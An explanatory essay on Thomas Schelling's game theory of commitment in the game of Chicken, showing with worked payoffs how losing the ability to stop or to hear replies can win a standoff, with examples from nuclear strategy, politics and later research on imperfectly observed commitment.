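# Last clear chance: gaining the advantage by being unable to stop or unable to hear

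## A crash that either side can prevent

Two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Either driver can prevent a collision by stopping, and each would rather the other did. Suppose the first driver's brakes fail and the second driver sees it happen. Only the second driver can now prevent the crash, so the second driver stops, and the first driver gets to cross first because the first car can't stop.

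The American economist Thomas Schelling built much of his account of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on cases of this kind. When both sides want to avoid a collision, the side that can no longer prevent it often comes out ahead, because the other must then give way. A side can lose the ability to prevent the collision by accident, as the driver with the failed brakes did, or give it up on purpose as a tactic. It can gain a similar advantage by making itself impossible to reach, so that no plea, threat or warning can change its mind. In accident law, the party that can still prevent a collision after the other no longer can has the "last clear chance", and the tactic is to leave that chance to the other side.

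### Chicken and its three equilibria

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a standard model for the two cars called Chicken, which is named after a dare. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959), in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, described two very fast cars that start towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line. If one driver swerves first, the other shouts "Chicken!" in passing, and everybody despises the one who swerved. Russell was criticizing the policy that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, called brinkmanship. He complained that people thought the boys who played Chicken were decadent, yet on each side of the Cold War they credited their own statesmen with wisdom and courage for playing the same game with hundreds of millions of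 lives.

In game theorists' narrower version, each driver either yields or goes on. The game is Chicken whenever both drivers rank the four outcomes in this order, from best to worst: going on while the other yields, both yielding, yielding while the other goes on, and crashing. Any numbers in that order will do. The following set, the standard payoffs, is easy to calculate with. Each cell gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

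| | Second driver yields | Second driver goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **First driver goes on** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The same payoff table applies to situations other than a car crash. Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that Chicken is mathematically equivalent to Hawk-Dove, the biologists' model of two animals contesting food, and to Snowdrift, in which two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift and each hopes the other will get out and shovel. The Snowdrift drivers can't collide, but the same reasoning applies because their worst result is that neither shovels and both stay stuck.

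An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for caring about equilibria. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to do something else, so believing the prediction would make it false. Both drivers yielding is not an equilibrium, because either could get +1 instead of 0 by going on. Both going on is not one either, because either could cut a loss of 10 to a loss of 1 by yielding. The two equilibria are the outcomes in which one driver goes on and the other yields. The driver who goes on already has the best outcome available, and the driver who yields would get −10 instead of −1 by going on too.

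In a third equilibrium, both drivers act at random. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver goes on. Going on then has an average payoff of (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10) = 1 − 11*p*, and yielding has an average payoff of −*p*. A driver will choose at random only if the two payoffs are equal, which happens at *p* = 0.1, so each driver goes on one time in ten. Both yield in 81% of encounters, one goes on while the other yields in 18%, and they crash in 1%. Each driver's average payoff is −0.1, slightly worse than if both had agreed to yield.

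A worse crash changes these figures by making drivers more careful, but it does not settle which of them should cross first. The dictionary entry *Game of Chicken* on the website GameTheory.net uses the same payoffs except that a crash is −100. In the calculation, each driver then goes on one time in a hundred, and one encounter in ten thousand ends in a crash.

That is the main difficulty with the game. Schelling asked which of two trucks loaded with dynamite would back up if they met on a road wide enough for one. Each driver backs up only if he expects the other not to, but the other's choice depends on what he expects the first to do, and so on without end. Sometimes the surroundings settle the matter, as a priority sign would. Myerson makes a similar point with a game in which two people stand next to a valuable object and each can claim it or defer. This game also has two one-sided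 equilibria and a random one. Myerson interprets the one-sided equilibria as ownership. If both people assume the object belongs to the first, the second does best to leave it alone, which confirms the belief. For cases with no sign or custom, Schelling looked at how the drivers can change each other's expectations before they meet.

### Commitment, or moving first

A commitment is an irreversible choice, made before the other side chooses, that removes some of one's own options. Its effect on Chicken is easiest to see when the drivers choose in turn. The first makes an irreversible choice to go on or yield, in view of the second, who then decides. If the first goes on, the second gets −1 by yielding and −10 by going on, so the second yields. If the first yields, the second goes on and gets +1. The first driver can predict that going on will bring +1 and yielding −1, and so goes on. Only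 one of the three equilibria survives, the one the first driver prefers.

The second driver might try to avoid having to yield by announcing beforehand that she will go on no matter what. This can be an equilibrium: if the first driver believes her, he does best to yield, and as long as he yields, she never has to act on her words. But once he has gone on, she would lose 10 by carrying out the announcement and only 1 by yielding. Szabó and Fáth credit the economist Reinhard Selten with the refinement, published in 1965, that rules out equilibria resting on threats or promises the speaker would have no reason to keep when the time came. Her announcement therefore gives the first driver no reason to yield unless she too has done something that binds her.

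Schelling showed that a player, such as a driver, commits himself by visibly and irreversibly lowering some of his own payoffs. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to have it for $16,000. If he merely says that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe that he would refuse it and must either take $16,000 or keep the house.

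The same device works on the bridge if the bet is large enough. Suppose the first driver forfeits 5 units if he yields. If the second driver goes on, he now gets −6 for yielding and −10 for a crash, so he would still yield, and she can still hope to make him do so. The forfeit has to exceed 9, the difference between −10 for a crash and −1 for yielding when she goes on. With a forfeit of 10, yielding gives him −10 if she yields and −11 if she goes on, while going on gives him +1 and −10. He will therefore go on whatever she does, and since she can see this, her best reply is to stop. He never loses the forfeit. By making two of his four outcomes worse and none better, he has raised his result from an expected −0.1 to a certain +1.

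Schelling thought this the most striking principle of games in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. He used the term "strategic move" for any action that leads the other person to choose in your favour by changing what they expect you to do. Such a move restricts the other side's choices by restricting your own. The idea makes no sense in a game of pure conflict. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so whoever shows a coin first loses. When players are rational and fully informed, moving first is never an advantage in such a game, but in Chicken it can win the whole prize.

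The standard payoff table shows none of this because it treats the two choices as simultaneous. The mathematician John von Neumann had argued that any game played over time reduces to a single table in which each player picks a complete plan in advance. Myerson accepts the argument but notes that the reduction tends to hide questions of timing and information, which were the ones that interested Schelling. Schelling did this reduction for a game with two choices a side, and adding one player's option to commit himself beforehand turned a table of four cells into one of 96. Crossing out inferior plans one after another still led to the right answer, but a reader could no longer see from the table who had moved first or how the other player had found out.

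A commitment helps a driver only if the other driver knows about it. Suppose the first driver has bound himself to go on, and the second, not knowing this, still goes on one time in ten, as in the random equilibrium. The risk of a crash rises from 1% to 10%, and her average payoff falls from −0.1 to −1.9. He gets +1 nine times in ten and −10 the tenth time, so his average payoff stays at −0.1. The commitment must also hold. In the house example, Schelling noted that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. If that worked, the buyer would be back where he started.

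### Three periods before a collision

Real drivers can choose more than once as they approach each other, and their options run out at different moments. Schelling returned to the idea in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he divided the approach to an accident into three periods. Either party can avert the collision in the first period, and neither can in the last. Between them there is very likely a period in which one party still controls events and the other cannot stop or turn aside.

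Suppose a loaded lorry and a small car approach the bridge at the same speed and from the same distance, and the lorry needs 100 metres to stop and the car 40. While they are more than 100 metres from the bridge, either driver can prevent the crash. Between 100 metres and 40 only the car's driver can, and after that nobody can. For those 60 metres the car's driver has the last clear chance, and the lorry driver has in effect already moved. Two identical cars at the same speed would lose their chances at the same moment, so there would be no middle period. A driver can create one by speeding up, though, since a faster car needs more room to stop. In the earlier book, Schelling gives the example of a driver who goes so fast that he cannot stop, so that the other driver, if he realises it, has to yield.

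The legal doctrine, as Schelling summarised it, holds the party with the last clear chance to prevent a collision responsible for it. He observed that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that arranges matters to its liking and leaves the last clear chance to the other. Someone who wants to avoid blame and someone who wants the bridge should therefore both want the other party to have the last chance.

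When only the car's driver can still prevent the crash, her decision settles the outcome. A court uses this fact afterwards to decide who should bear the loss, while the lorry driver uses it beforehand to predict that she will prefer a loss of 1 to a loss of 10. She loses either way, because she gives up the bridge if she uses her chance, and the doctrine holds her responsible for the crash if she does not.

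### Unable to stop, unable to hear

A driver with no brakes and a driver who cannot hear the horn both leave the other side with the burden of preventing a crash, though in different ways. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains that some opponents are hard to intimidate because a threat to harm them unless they comply cannot work if they cannot hear it or cannot control themselves.

Incapacity means being physically or institutionally unable to change course. It removes an option, so a driver without brakes can no longer choose the top row of the table, in which he yields. The second driver needs to know only that the first cannot yield, and it makes no difference whether the first wrecked his brakes deliberately or neglected them for years. Schelling concluded more generally that a player wins without making any move if his payoffs already have the shape that a winning commitment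 would give them. For example, the injured driver in the snowdrift does not have to threaten to stay in the car.

An unreachable party cannot receive messages, though it may still be able to send them. Such a driver has working brakes and could stop at any time during the first period, but the second driver cannot influence whether he does. If she binds herself to go on, he will not learn of it and will choose as he would have anyway, so she gains nothing by committing and may lose 10. In Schelling's version, a person who cannot receive messages, and whose opponent knows it, cannot be deterred from his own commitment by news of his opponent's.

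But she can't conclude from his deafness alone that he will go on. If he has made no commitment, or if she has not heard of one, neither driver knows what the other will do. They are back in the simultaneous game, which has three equilibria and an average payoff of −0.1 if they act at random. If she saw that he had no brakes, she would know he could not stop. If he is only unreachable, she needs another reason to expect him on the bridge, such as an announcement he made before he stopped listening or a reputation for never giving way.

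## Losing control so that only the other side can stop

A driver who can see that the other vehicle has no brakes can expect it on the bridge. Whether she can avoid a crash depends on her distance and speed. Suppose a truck and a car approach the one-lane bridge from equal distances, both at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). The truck needs 120 metres to stop and the car needs 50. The truck's driver can stop in time only until six seconds before the bridge, and the car's driver until 2.5 seconds before it. For the 3.5 seconds in between, only the car's driver can prevent the crash.

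Game theorists solve a sequence like this by backward induction, which starts with the last choice anyone can make and works back to the choice before it, made by someone who can foresee the last one. The same reasoning explains why the first driver won when the two chose in turn. In the final 2.5 seconds neither driver has a choice. In the 3.5 seconds before that, only the car's driver has one, and if the truck has not braked she will stop, losing 1 rather than 10. The truck driver can foresee this at the 120-metre point, his last chance to brake, so he does not brake. She can hoot and flash her lights before he gets there, but this does not change what she would lose by going on afterwards, so he has no reason to take notice.

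Once he has passed the 120-metre point, his fear of the crash does not help her. Even if he would lose 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, she will still stop, because she compares only her own losses. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling makes the same point about a threat that only the other side's compliance can stop. It would not matter which side feared the consequences more, as long as the threatened side knew that it alone could avert them.

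The tactic works only if the truck driver's loss of control is irreversible and the car's driver sees it in time, can still stop, and prefers yielding to crashing. Schelling's examples, from roads, railways, battlefields and Congress, meet these conditions to varying degrees.

### Explosives, a ravine and a railway line

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling considers a man who visibly carries explosives, so that anyone who attacks him will obviously die with him. He argues that this deters attackers much better than if the man kept any control over the explosives. His later book discusses a similar figure from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies nitroglycerin to anarchists in London. The police know who he is but leave him alone, because he keeps one hand in his pocket on a rubber ball that would set off a flask of nitroglycerin. Unlike the first man, the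 chemist has control, since he could decide not to squeeze. He tells a companion that the explosive alone does not protect him and that he is safe only because the police believe he would use it. If the flask went off automatically whenever somebody grabbed him, his safety would not depend on what the police believed about his character.

An army can give up its option to retreat by burning the bridge behind it. An enemy who kept advancing because he expected the army to run now has to consider what it will do when it can't. The Greek commander Xenophon did much the same when he faced an attack he had not sought, and placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine. He also wanted the enemy to think they could easily retreat in every direction. On another occasion, when he had to attack a hill, he left its defenders a way out. Schelling quotes similar advice from the Chinese strategist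 Sun Tzu, who told generals to leave an outlet when they surrounded an army. If both armies had a ravine behind them, neither could avoid the battle.

The protesters in Schelling's next example meet the condition about irreversibility only for a moment. He says that Mohandas Gandhi could stop trains by encouraging his followers to lie on the tracks, and that protesters against segregation stopped bulldozers on building sites in the same way. He explains that if a bulldozer can stop more quickly than a person lying down can get out of its way, there comes a point when only the operator can prevent the death. This explanation works for a slow bulldozer, but a moving train takes much longer to stop than a person takes to stand up, so the driver loses his chance to prevent the death while the person on the track still has one. Unless the crowd was too dense to move quickly, or the train had not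 yet set off, Gandhi's followers depended on the driver's belief that they would stay where they were, which makes them more like Conrad's chemist than a truck without brakes.

### How much time the other side needs

Schelling's speeding driver may leave the other driver too little time to react. Suppose two identical cars can each stop in 50 metres from 20 metres a second and are due to reach the bridge together. The first driver speeds up to 30. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so he now needs 112.5 metres and loses his chance to stop 3.75 seconds from the bridge. The second driver, still at 20, loses hers at 2.5 seconds. She therefore has 1.25 seconds to judge his speed, realise that he can't stop and brake. If that takes her 1.5 seconds, they crash, unless she drew the right conclusion earlier, when she saw him accelerate. If she took the same 1.5 seconds to react to the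 truck, she would have two seconds to spare.

She doesn't have to be certain that he can't stop. Suppose he would yield if he could, and let *q* be the probability she gives to his being unable to stop. By the same calculation as for the random equilibrium, she does better to stop if *q* is above one in ten. If she would lose 100 in a crash, *q* would only have to be above one in a hundred. A driver with a lot to lose can therefore be right to stop on weak evidence that the other driver can't, which makes it tempting to fake that evidence.

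It is harder to use speed against somebody who is already in the way. Schelling compares a driver who parks across a road with one who tries to move him by driving at him. The parked driver only has to sit there, and the other must decide whether to collide. If the parked driver needs five seconds to start his engine and clear the road, a car coming at 20 metres a second can still stop until 2.5 seconds before the collision, when it is too late for him to get away. To leave the decision to him, the approaching driver must lose the ability to stop more than five seconds before the collision, which with the same brakes means driving faster than 40 metres a second (144 km/h). The truck could do it at 20, with a second to spare. This is one reason Schelling distinguished deterrence, which is meant to keep somebody from acting, from what he called compellence, which is meant to make somebody act.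 An army can deter by digging in and waiting, but it has to move to compel, and it has to get the timing right.

Schelling's main example of compellence is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States sent its navy to stop ships bound for Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from the island. Once the navy was in place it could wait, and the Soviet government had about 48 hours to decide whether its ships should seek a collision. Modern communications allowed it to recall them. If the ships had been beyond recall, Schelling wrote, the blockade would have been a preparation for an inevitable engagement. Unlike the truck driver, the American navy had not lost control, since its ships could physically have moved out of the way. They stayed because of the diplomatic damage that backing down would have done after the president had announced the blockade.

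### When the other side would rather pay

The bulldozer operator is in no physical danger from the person lying in front of him. He stops because he does not want to kill anybody, or because he fears what would happen to him if he did. The −10 payoff in the table covers these motives as well as physical injury, and the tactic would fail against an operator who had neither. With two cars, it is easy to assume that the other side prefers yielding to a crash, but in other cases the tactic's success depends on whether that is true.

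According to Schelling, Congress uses the tactic on the president when it attaches a rider to a bill at the end of a session. A rider is an extra provision, often one that the president would veto on its own. American rules allowed him to accept or veto only the whole bill. In the middle of a session he could veto it and expect Congress to send a cleaner version, but once the members have gone home, the bill fails unless he signs it. He will sign if he prefers the bill with the rider to no bill. If Congress has misjudged and he prefers no bill, he will veto it, and Congress will have gained nothing by adjourning.

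In another of Schelling's examples, the two sides are allies. Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Communist mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so if the Communists attacked, the troops would have to fight and the United States would probably have to help them. Schelling thought this was shrewd, because it tied the Americans to the island as well as Chiang. The Americans had little wish to take risks for Quemoy, and he guessed that nearly everyone in the country, surely including the president, would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk it. Chiang could have brought the troops home in a quiet month, so he had given up less control than the truck driver, but he only needed to be unable to withdraw during an attack. From 1958 the Communists also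 kept up enough military pressure to make any withdrawal look like a retreat, which made it harder for the Americans to abandon the position.

The economist Arthur Smithies used the term "coercive deficiency" for a tactic he found in government offices, which deliberately spend their annual allowance so early in the year that their need for more becomes irresistibly urgent. An office that has 12 million dollars for the year and spends 2 million a month has nothing left by the end of June, and the legislature must either find more money or let the service stop. Schelling cites this as a case in which weakness gives a party bargaining strength, because once somebody has lost the power to help himself, others with a stake in the matter have to bear the cost. He mentions handing out the budget in portions as a remedy. An office that receives 1 million a month can still run out every month, but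 it cannot spend July's money in March. The tactic also depends on the office providing a service that the legislature would miss.

In a gradual version, the party applying the pressure does not have to lose control. Schelling observes that a threat to kill somebody may be hard to believe, while cutting off his food might make him submit. A landlord seldom throws tenants out by force, and does better to turn off the water and electricity and wait. Waiting does the landlord little harm while the tenants get steadily more uncomfortable, and he never reaches a moment when he has to do something terrible and might lose his nerve. If only the tenants know how close they are to disaster, then in Schelling's view they really do have the last clear chance, and other people will blame their stubbornness if it ends badly.

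In June 1945, French forces under Charles de Gaulle were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and had announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle, his ally, that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended completely on those supplies, so it left. Truman could have restored the supplies at any time, so de Gaulle might have tried to outwait him. Schelling says that an action either side can stop becomes a test of nerves or endurance. Truman won this test easily because waiting hurt him much less than it hurt the French.

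### The steering wheel out of the window

The best-known illustration of the tactic is a driver who pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window. It comes from *On Escalation* (1965) by Herman Kahn, an American physicist and nuclear strategist, who wrote of a Chicken player throwing out the wheel once his car had reached high speed. In Schelling's chapter on commitment, the drivers instead rely on speed or on parking across the road. A review of Kahn's book in The New York Review of Books reports that he described the step-by-step worsening of an international crisis as a competition in risk-taking, not unlike Chicken. He also warned that war might very probably come from playing the game once too often.

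The New Statesman mentions throwing away the steering wheel and pretending to be drunk as ways in which it could be rational for a driver to appear irrational. A driver who seems drunk leaves his opponent guessing about what he will do, and if she sees through the act, the game is the same as before. Throwing away the wheel can work even if the driver is sober and wishes he could swerve, because his opponent does not have to guess his state of mind. She does have to see the discarded wheel, though, and if she has thrown hers away too, neither of them can swerve.

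Throwing away the steering wheel works better on Russell's long straight road, where yielding means swerving, than on the bridge, where yielding means stopping. A driver without a wheel can still brake, so on the bridge he would have to remove the brake pedal instead.

### Keeping options and destroying them

Schelling did not think governments could simply copy the driver. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the American politician Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, they would burn and Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". His colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Pierre Gallois, a French general who wrote about nuclear strategy, admired the performance and thought the United States needed something similar. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling doubts it. He argues that a government that has to look responsible cannot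 seem impetuous forever, and that one that spends 50 billion dollars a year on defence should not have to depend on others guessing its president's temper. Khrushchev and his colleagues had also only claimed that the launch would be automatic, without showing Harriman any mechanism.

Displays like this can still have some effect. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, he said that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from the island against a country in the Western hemisphere with a full retaliatory response on the Soviet Union. This threat was hard to reconcile with the strategy of controlled and flexible response that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had explained less than six months earlier. But Schelling did not find the threat entirely incredible. He thought officials would probably have treated it as policy in the middle of a crisis, so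 making it must have raised the chance that a single nuclear explosion would start an all-out war.

Schelling had no objection in principle to a truly automatic response. He thought it would not be crazy for the United States to arrange things so that it had to carry out a threat, provided that the Soviet leaders understood the consequences and could control themselves. But he thought it would be hard to make them believe in such an arrangement, since they would expect the Americans to think again at the last moment and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance". Some governments had tried to remove that possibility by law. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to assume that any order to stop was false. Schelling thought such rules could make a country's resistance more credible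 but could also be quite dangerous.

The Defense Department was moving in the opposite direction at the time, toward giving the country plenty of options for responding to an enemy. Schelling called this a good principle and said that the contrary principle, that some options are an embarrassment, was good too. He illustrated the change of mind this second principle requires with two articles by Dulles. In 1954 Dulles wanted the United States to keep to itself when, where and how it would respond to aggression, which kept the last decision in Washington. By 1957 he wanted forces around the Soviet bloc strong enough to leave that decision to the attacker, who would have to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war himself.

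Schelling found evidence in Berlin that destroying one's own options can work. The American garrison in West Berlin had about 7,000 soldiers. They could not have defeated the Soviet army, but if they had died fighting it, the United States could hardly have stayed out. The Soviets did not attack them. The Western commitment to East Berlin was vague, and when the Wall went up in 1961 the West could decide it had no obligation to knock it down. Schelling suspected that the Soviets had foreseen this. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because attacking Western troops was also a much bigger step than building a wall on one's own side of the line.

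The argument for keeping options is that a side may be wrong about its opponent. Schelling says an escape hatch is useful to somebody who finds halfway through that he has misjudged his opponent or made an impossible demand, but an embarrassment if the opponent knows about it. The truck driver's choice at the 120-metre point shows how sure he has to be. If he brakes, he gets −1 for certain. If he doesn't, let *r* be the probability that the car's driver fails to stop, because she is looking at her phone or has bad brakes of her own. His average payoff is then 1 − 11*r*, which is better than −1 as long as *r* is below two in eleven, or about 18%. If his payoff from a crash were −100, he should brake unless *r* is below about 2%, and if it were −1,000,000, unless *r* is below about two in a million. In the first 3.5-second example, his own losses didn't affect his choice because she was sure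 to stop. They matter as soon as she might not, so a government that threatens nuclear war has to be far surer of its opponent than a truck driver does.

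## Announcing a choice and then hearing no reply

A driver whose brakes work can still get to cross the bridge first if he says that he is going on and then cannot hear the answer. Schelling approached this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* by imagining a culture in which everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When two people there haggle over a house, the first to say those words with a price gets that price, whether it is the buyer at $16,000 or the seller at $19,000.

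Now suppose the seller cannot receive messages and the buyer knows this. If the buyer swears to pay no more than $16,000, the seller will not hear it and will still swear to accept no less than $19,000. Both would be bound to prices that don't match and the house would stay unsold, so the buyer does better not to swear. This is why Schelling thinks a one-sided failure of communication may well favour the person who cannot receive messages. If neither side hears the other in time, as when letters cross in the post, each may commit without knowing what the other has done.

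Schelling thought that other kinds of ignorance could help in the same way. A newcomer who does not recognise the ceremonies by which the other side binds itself is hard to commit against, because the other side knows that only its own restraint can prevent a deadlock. Even a person who cannot get messages out may make the other side hold back, if he can pretend not to know this. The other side then has to worry that he will bind himself, believing that everybody has heard. A seller can also cut off communication on purpose by sending a messenger with an offer and a deadline, and staying too far away for new instructions to arrive in time. The messenger then cannot change the price, whatever the buyer argues.

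### A phone call, a hearing aid and a radio

In one of Schelling's examples, a husband and wife are arguing by telephone over where to meet for dinner, and the wife wins by saying where she is going and hanging up. She has to name the restaurant first, because otherwise neither of them would know where to go. In another, a person who likes things as they are evades any discussion of alternatives, even by turning off his hearing aid. He doesn't need to announce anything, since everybody already knows what will happen if nobody agrees on a change.

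The best-known example is a parachutist whose radio can send but not receive. The one-way radio is Schelling's, though versions that circulate online add a prize for meeting and a parachutist who broke the receiver on purpose. Schelling introduces the radio at the end of a puzzle in which two people parachute unexpectedly into unfamiliar country. Each has the same map, neither knows where the other has landed, and they must meet quickly to be rescued. They can't communicate, so each has to guess where the other will expect to meet. When Schelling tried this on a small group with a map that showed one bridge, seven out of eight chose the bridge.

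Schelling then assumed that the parachutists dislike walking, so each wants the meeting place to be nearby. In one version, the first parachutist knows where the second has landed, the second doesn't know where the first is, and both are aware of this. Most people playing the second parachutist stayed where they were, and nearly all those playing the first walked the whole way. Schelling thought it might be better still to be able to send but not receive. If a parachutist gives his position, explains that his receiver is dead and says he will wait there, the other has no choice but to come. She could propose meeting halfway, but he would not hear her. Schelling called his samples unscientific, and his subjects filled in questionnaires rather than actually walking, so the test shows only that people see the logic.

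A dead receiver protects the parachutist from argument and also gives the other parachutist a good reason to believe that he will stay where he is. He doesn't know where she is, so he couldn't walk to her even if he took pity on her, and his own position is the only place they both know about. She can't check whether the receiver is really dead, though. If he is pretending, and she replies that she has sprained her ankle and can't move, he loses his advantage, because he now knows where she is and has to go to her or give up the rescue. If the receiver really is broken, he won't hear her and will go on waiting for somebody who can't come.

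Schelling tried the same idea with a game about letters of the alphabet. Two players each write down one of five letters and win money only if they choose the same one. The prizes differ, and neither player knows what the other would get. One player proposes R, which is worth $5 to him, and the organiser then forbids any more messages. For the player who hears the proposal, R is worth $2 and L is worth $5, but he can't say so. If he writes L, he wins only if the proposer also writes L, which the proposer has no reason to do. Schelling found that in games like these, the player who is worse off at the obvious choice quite often accepts it because he knows the other expects him to.

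The wife's announcement is easy to believe. Whichever restaurant she intends to go to, she wants her husband to know the truth, because the worst outcome for both of them is to eat in different places. On the bridge, the first driver has a reason to lie. If he secretly means to yield but the second driver believes he is going on, she will yield too, and he will get 0 instead of −1. Since he wants her to believe he is going on whatever he intends, she learns little from his saying so. The wife can hang up once she has named the restaurant, but the driver also needs to give some evidence that he means what he says.

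### Cancelling a first move and making one

Being unable to hear can benefit the first driver in two ways, and the standard payoffs give a value to each. Suppose the second driver can commit to going on before the first driver acts. If he hears that she has committed, he will yield.

| Situation | What follows | First driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She binds herself and he hears of it | He yields | −1 |
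| He can't hear and has announced nothing | Neither knows what the other will do | −0.1 on average, if both act at random |
| He announces that he is going on, she believes him, and he can't hear | She yields | +1 |

Deafness alone cancels her first move, but it improves his payoff by 0.9 only if both of them act at random. If everybody knows that drivers from his side of the river give way, she will expect him to yield, he will expect her to go on, and he will get −1 whether he can hear or not. To be sure of the other 1.1 units, he has to make her expect him to drive onto the bridge.

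Being unable to hear a reply helps a driver only if he could still take back his announcement. If he has removed his brakes in front of the other driver, nothing she says can change what he will do, so he may as well leave the radio on. If he still has his brakes and has only said that he is going on, she could reply over the radio that she has bound herself to go on as well, and he would then yield. If he can't hear that reply, he will stop only if he changes his mind on his own. She should therefore yield if she thinks the chance that he will keep going is above one in ten, which means he might be bluffing most of the time and still get across first.

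Being unable to hear a reply gives an advantage only if the other side has no other way to send one. A driver with no radio can still see the road, so the second driver can send him a message by throwing her brake pedal out of the window in front of him. Some drivers avoid eye contact for this reason. The parachutist had a stronger position because the radio was the only channel between him and his partner.

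He also has to make his announcement before he loses his hearing, or be able to send one afterwards. Someone who can neither send nor receive messages gets only the benefit in the second row of the table. That benefit also depends on her knowing that he is deaf. If she doesn't, she may bind herself to go on, expecting him to yield when he hears of it, and he will drive onto the bridge without knowing that she can no longer stop.

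### Whether the other driver will look

So far the second driver has received the first driver's message perfectly and at no cost. The economist Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that the first mover's advantage disappears if the other side observes his choice with even slight noise. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, reached a similar result for a second mover who can see the first move perfectly but has to pay a small fee to look.

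In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) use an example with two firms that sell the same product. The leader can produce a normal or large amount, and the follower can produce a normal amount or cut back. Each cell gives the leader's profit, then the follower's.

| | Follower produces the normal amount | Follower cuts back |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces the normal amount** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
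| **Leader produces a large amount** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with the normal amount whatever the follower does, so both produce the normal amount and earn 6. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its choice, the leader produces the large amount, the follower cuts back, and the leader earns 7, which is 1 more than it earns without the commitment.

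Now suppose the follower must pay 0.1 to see what the leader has done. If the follower is sure that the leader has produced the large amount, it has no reason to pay and will cut back without looking. But if the follower isn't looking, the leader can produce the normal amount and earn 10. The follower can work this out, so it won't expect the large amount, and both firms end up with 6. In Bagwell's version, the follower sees the leader's choice for free but sometimes gets it wrong. If it is already certain what the leader has done, it will treat any contrary sign as an error, so the leader again gains nothing by committing.

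These results hold only if neither side acts at random. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which players sometimes do. When the noise is small, its outcome is close to that of a visible first move. Várdy found the same when the follower must pay a fee to look. With the two firms and a fee of 0.1, the leader produces the large amount 95% of the time and the normal amount 5%. That leaves the follower just enough doubt to make looking worth the fee, and it looks 75% of the time. The leader then earns 7 on average from either choice, the same as if the follower always saw its choice.

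In this example, the leader is tempted to abandon its commitment when the follower cuts back without looking. The first driver in Chicken has no such temptation when the second driver yields without looking, because going on gives him +1 and yielding would give him 0. So the outcome in which he goes on and she yields remains an equilibrium even if she never looks.

The opposite outcome also becomes possible again. If she is certain that he will yield, she won't pay to look, and she will go on. He knows that she isn't looking and wouldn't see him commit himself, so he yields, because −1 is better than −10. Neither has a reason to change. When she could see his move for free, he could rule this outcome out by moving first. With any fee, the same argument no longer rules it out, and the drivers again need a custom or a reputation to tell them who should cross.

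There is also a third equilibrium, in which he does no better. With a fee of 0.09, he goes on one time in a hundred. She looks nine times in eleven and goes on without looking the other two. He gets −1 on average, which is less than the −0.1 he would get if she couldn't look. Being able to look for a small fee helps her rather than him, because when he yields, she finds out and takes the bridge.

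But the outcome she prefers holds only if she is almost certain that he will not go on. If *p* is the probability she gives to his going on, looking and then doing whatever is best has an average payoff of 1 − 2*p* minus the fee, while going on without looking has an average payoff of 1 − 11*p*. Looking is better if *p* is more than a ninth of the fee. With a fee of 0.09, she does better to look if *p* is above 0.01, unless *p* is so high that she would yield without looking.

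Noisy observation gives a similar result. Suppose she can look without penalty but misreads what he has done one time in a hundred, and that she should stop if the probability of his going on is above one in ten. Seeing him apparently committed will raise it above that level if she put it above about one in 900 before looking. A driver who has met a stranger on a narrow bridge is unlikely to have put it lower.

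Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer make this objection in general terms. They argue that the first mover's advantage disappears only if the second mover has no doubt at all about what the first has done. In practice she will usually have some doubt about his preferences, beliefs or rationality. She will then be willing to pay something to look, so he can gain by committing. They describe their contribution as a different way of looking at the value of commitment and don't claim to have proved anything new about it.

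They also consider a leader who knows only the probability that the follower can see. In their example of two firms, the leader does best to commit if that probability is at least three in four. The threshold is higher in Chicken because a mistake does more harm. If the first driver fears that the second will go on when she can't see him, then going on gives him +1 if she can see him and −10 if she can't, while yielding gives him −1. He should go on if the chance that she can see him is above nine in eleven, or about 82%. If she knows the chance is that high, she should expect him on the bridge and yield even when she can't see him. On a foggy night when half the drivers could see, he would need some other reason to expect her to yield.

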